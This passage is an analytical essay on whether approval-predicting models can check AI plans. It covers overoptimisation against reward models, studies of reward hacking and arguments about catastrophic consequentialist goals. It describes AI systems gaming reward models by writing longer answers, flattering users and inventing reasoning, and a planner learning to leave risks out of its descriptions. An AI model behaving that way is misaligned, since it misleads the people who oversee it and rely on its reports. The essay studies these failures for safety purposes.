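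The same evidence should change people's views by different amounts, depending on what they expected. Suppose someone thought there was a 95% chance that models like GPT-4 would answer moral questions well if alignment is hard, and a 99% chance if it is easy. Good answers should then raise their odds that alignment is easy by a factor of only 99/95, or about 1.04. Someone who had put the chances at 30% and 60% should double their odds.

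The prediction from 2021 or 2022 is weak support for the critics, because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and had already answered many such questions. One later reviewer of the essay thought the relevant comparison was 2007 with 2023. In 2007, the reviewer wrote, people knew that a superintelligence could extract human values, but this was no help if it would kill everyone first. They hadn't expected that a much weaker and fairly harmless system could do it too. Bensinger had conceded part of this before Barnett wrote the essay. He and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, before it could match humans in general science, and he called this an update to some of their models of AI.

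There was some surprise about the timing, which matters a great deal for Drexler. An approval model that arrives years before superintelligence gives developers time to find its errors and build systems around it, but one that arrives only with superintelligence is useless as a safeguard against it.

### What people say and what they would say on reflection

The critics had a further objection, which is stronger against Drexler. One commenter pointed out that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would want after long reflection, with more knowledge and after hearing one another's arguments. Yudkowsky calls one version of this idea coherent extrapolated volition.

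What people approve of now can differ from what they would approve of after learning more and thinking it over. A town may approve of draining its marsh this year but, after a decade of reading about flooding and discussing it, wish that it hadn't. Even a perfect forecast of this year's survey would be wrong about the later opinion. Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values is identifying concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a human does not supply such concepts.

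Barnett replied that this raises the standard. Yudkowsky had written that when he called alignment difficult, he meant it would be hard even to build an AI that almost certainly wouldn't kill everyone, let alone one with perfect goals or satisfactory answers to moral dilemmas. People who merely answer a survey can identify killing everyone as bad. MIRI had also suggested building AI systems for limited tasks before anything more ambitious, and such systems would need only a rough idea of which side effects people mind.

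Both positions seem right about different uses of approval forecasts. They are enough to reject a plan that hardly anyone would accept now or later, but not to guide a system that searches for whatever people would rate most highly, because the highest ratings may go to plans that merely look good. Soares recalled an example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI tries to determine whether its goal is what humans value or what they give a thumbs up to. It can test this by building something that looks good to them but isn't. They will rate it highly, as an accurate forecast would predict, and the AI will have learned that the two goals differ.

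### A check and a target

Drexler mostly proposed using an approval model as a check. One system draws up a plan using its own criteria, and a separate model predicts how people would react. If the model predicts that they would clearly reject the plan, the system doesn't carry it out. If the prediction is uncertain, the system asks someone.

Developers can also use the forecasts as a target, by having a system choose or learn whatever the approval model scores highest. Chatbot training uses reward models this way. A model accurate enough to use as a check may not be accurate enough to use as a target, even though it predicts the same thing in both cases.

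When the model is used to check plans that come from elsewhere, it makes mistakes about as often as it did in testing. A system that searches for plans with high forecasts will find good plans, but also plans the model overrates. The harder it searches, the more overrated plans it will find, because a mistake in a plan's favour raises the forecast just as merit does.

In an invented example, people's average ratings of the plans a system might produce are spread evenly between −3 and +3. An approval model forecasts these ratings with errors spread evenly between −1 and +1. Its forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, the same as GPT-3.5's on moral scenarios. One plan in 10,000 is an appalling exception that people would rate −4, but something in its wording leads the model to forecast +4.

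Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the flaw. The flaw lowers the correlation by about 0.001, and a test with 464 scenarios, the number used to test GPT-3.5, would have less than a 5% chance of including even one of the appalling plans.

The table shows what happens if a system draws up plans at random and carries out the one with the highest forecast.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is appalling | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average human rating of the chosen plan |
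|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.0 | −1.4 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 4.0 | −4.0 |

Some searching helps, since the plan with the highest forecast out of 100 is much better than a random plan. Searching through more plans than that keeps raising the forecasts but makes the chosen plans worse, and someone who watched only the forecasts would think the plans were still improving.

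The same model works well as a check. If it rejects any plan with a forecast below −2, every plan that people would rate −3 fails. The check can't catch the appalling plans, but it doesn't select for them either, and they make up about 1.2 in 10,000 of the plans that pass, barely more than before.

A check can become a target without anyone intending it. If the system has to keep proposing plans until one gets a forecast above 3.9, it will end up with an appalling plan 19% of the time. So few plans reach this pass mark that applying it amounts to searching for high forecasts. The same thing happens more slowly if developers retrain the planner whenever the check rejects a plan, because the planner learns to produce whatever passes. Developers who want a check therefore have to keep the pass mark low and keep the planner from learning from the results, or at least monitor how much it learns.

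The flaw in the example is invented, but models do overrate some plans. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, gave a high rating to the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners. Asking several models helps only to the extent that they overrate different plans, and their errors tend to overlap.

One could instead try to correct the forecasts. In the example, plans with forecasts above 3.9 have an average human rating of only about 1.6, because some of them are appalling. Correcting the model would lower those forecasts to about 1.6, and the search would then choose plans that it had previously ranked slightly lower. But only about one random plan in 1,900 gets a forecast above 3.9, so a random sample would rarely reveal the problem. Testers would have to collect human ratings of the plans that a search selects. Drexler's contest to fool the AI would do something similar, provided that contestants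 look for bad plans with high forecasts as well as good plans with low ones.

### Measured overoptimisation

Researchers call the pattern in the table overoptimisation. The classic study of it in reward models is *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which circulated in 2022 and appeared at a conference in 2023. The study used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues optimised a language model's output against a different reward model, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

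They plotted the score against a quantity written K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those it would have produced without the proxy. For a system that picks the best of N outputs, the usual formula is

K = ln N − (N − 1) / N

The divergence, K, is 0 for a single output, 1.4 for the best of ten and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. At first, the gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of K, so doubling the early gain took about four times as much divergence.

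Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of human feedback behind the proxy. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons. They prove that the average gain over the original system cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

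where p is the fraction of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given request. The "min" means that the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Suppose p is 0.001 and M is 300,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is about 6.4, and no method can gain more than about 3.6 standard deviations. Picking the best of about 1,600 responses already brings K to 6.4. Any search beyond that can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain the information that would be needed to choose better.

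The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It compared 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 requests, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. Three much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and the researchers recorded its highest average gold score across the different numbers of answers.

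For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Each further gain therefore required many more comparisons than the last. If the first curve held, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and would require only 150 million. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond the data, but they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a target safe by collecting more ratings of the same type.

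The gold judge's choices were perfectly consistent in this test. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the 300,000 labels, the results followed the same pattern, but less closely.

The results probably make the proxies look better than they would in practice, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best amount of search for each one. Developers would have to rely on people to find that point, and people are slow and disagree. On the other hand, the proxies were small by current standards. All three were language models that had trained on a large amount of text before they learned from the comparisons, as Drexler's predictor would have. The experiment didn't test whether a much larger model resists overoptimisation for longer, and no person rated any of the answers.

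Changing the method of optimisation doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct preference optimisation* trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar deterioration when the model moves far from its starting point. The survey also reports that systems under this pressure typically learn to write longer answers, agree with the user and make up reasoning, all of which raise the score without improving the answer. These behaviours exploit recognisable weaknesses in human raters as well as in reward models, so part of the damage may come from predicting approval correctly.

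Aouad and colleagues list some partial remedies from earlier work. Developers can limit K, combine several reward models, or reduce uncertain scores, so that an output with an uncertain score ranks below one with a slightly lower but more certain score. Reducing uncertain scores resembles Drexler's advice to ask when in doubt, and both fail when a model is confidently wrong.

### How bad the worst case is

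Too much search does little harm if the unfamiliar options it finds are only mediocre. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an option that nobody has compared with any other is on average as good as what the system would otherwise have produced. A proxy that runs out of information therefore stops helping but does not cause a disaster.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume more pessimistically that an option that scores well for reasons unrelated to human preferences is much worse than doing nothing. They compare a robot controlled by a random neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot that skillfully pursues a random goal. The superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit its goal, and most arrangements of the world are terrible for people.

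They then ask how much information about human preferences a designer would have to convey to make a very capable system safe. They measure this in bits, as the mutual information between the true preferences and the proxy. A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 300,000 choices carry at most 300,000 bits. They argue that, under their conditions, safety would require an impractically large number of bits, whether the goals are learned from human choices or written by hand. The written record contains vastly more information than any set of comparisons, as someone who accepted Drexler's first premise might reply, but much of it repeats the same judgments about the same kinds of act, so it adds less than its size suggests.

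*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that giving an AI some good values does not mean that human values will get partial weight in the future it creates. If a system can reshape the world, people do well only if the outcome it most prefers, among those it can reach, includes people doing well. By this argument, a goal that captures 95% of what people care about may deliver far less than 95% of it, because the system is free to sacrifice the missing 5% completely. How much people would lose depends on what is in that 5%, since losing all concern for consent would be much worse than losing some variety in architecture.

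The assumptions in Marklund and colleagues' paper limit what it implies for Drexler. The system they study knows its environment thoroughly, maximises a fixed score and is judged only on outcomes. They contrast such goals with ones that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Forecasting whether people would approve of a described action is closer to evaluating actions directly, so the result may not apply to an approval model that judges actions one at a time. They also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as the best of 100 plans was better than a random one in the example. This is compatible with Drexler's picture of bounded services, but it gives developers little help in working out what the right amount is.

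### What the description leaves out

Even a perfect approval model evaluates only the plan described to it, so it would miss the fire on the drained marsh, which the description leaves out. As long as the model is used as a check on plans, that omission is unintentional, and better prediction of events might correct it.

The omission becomes more likely if the planner writes its own descriptions and developers reward it for favourable forecasts. If only some of its descriptions mention a fire risk, those that leave it out get higher forecasts, so training makes them more common. The planner doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone or even know about the risk, because a planner that never checks for bad consequences will have none to report.

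A separate system that isn't rewarded for favourable reactions could predict the consequences and write the description. This fits Drexler's division between predicting events and predicting approval. The system would have to decide what to include, since a full list of a drainage scheme's effects would run to thousands of pages and people would react to whatever came first. A model of what people care about could help with the selection, for example by putting the fire on page one and the colour of the pipes in an appendix, but only for effects that some system had already predicted.
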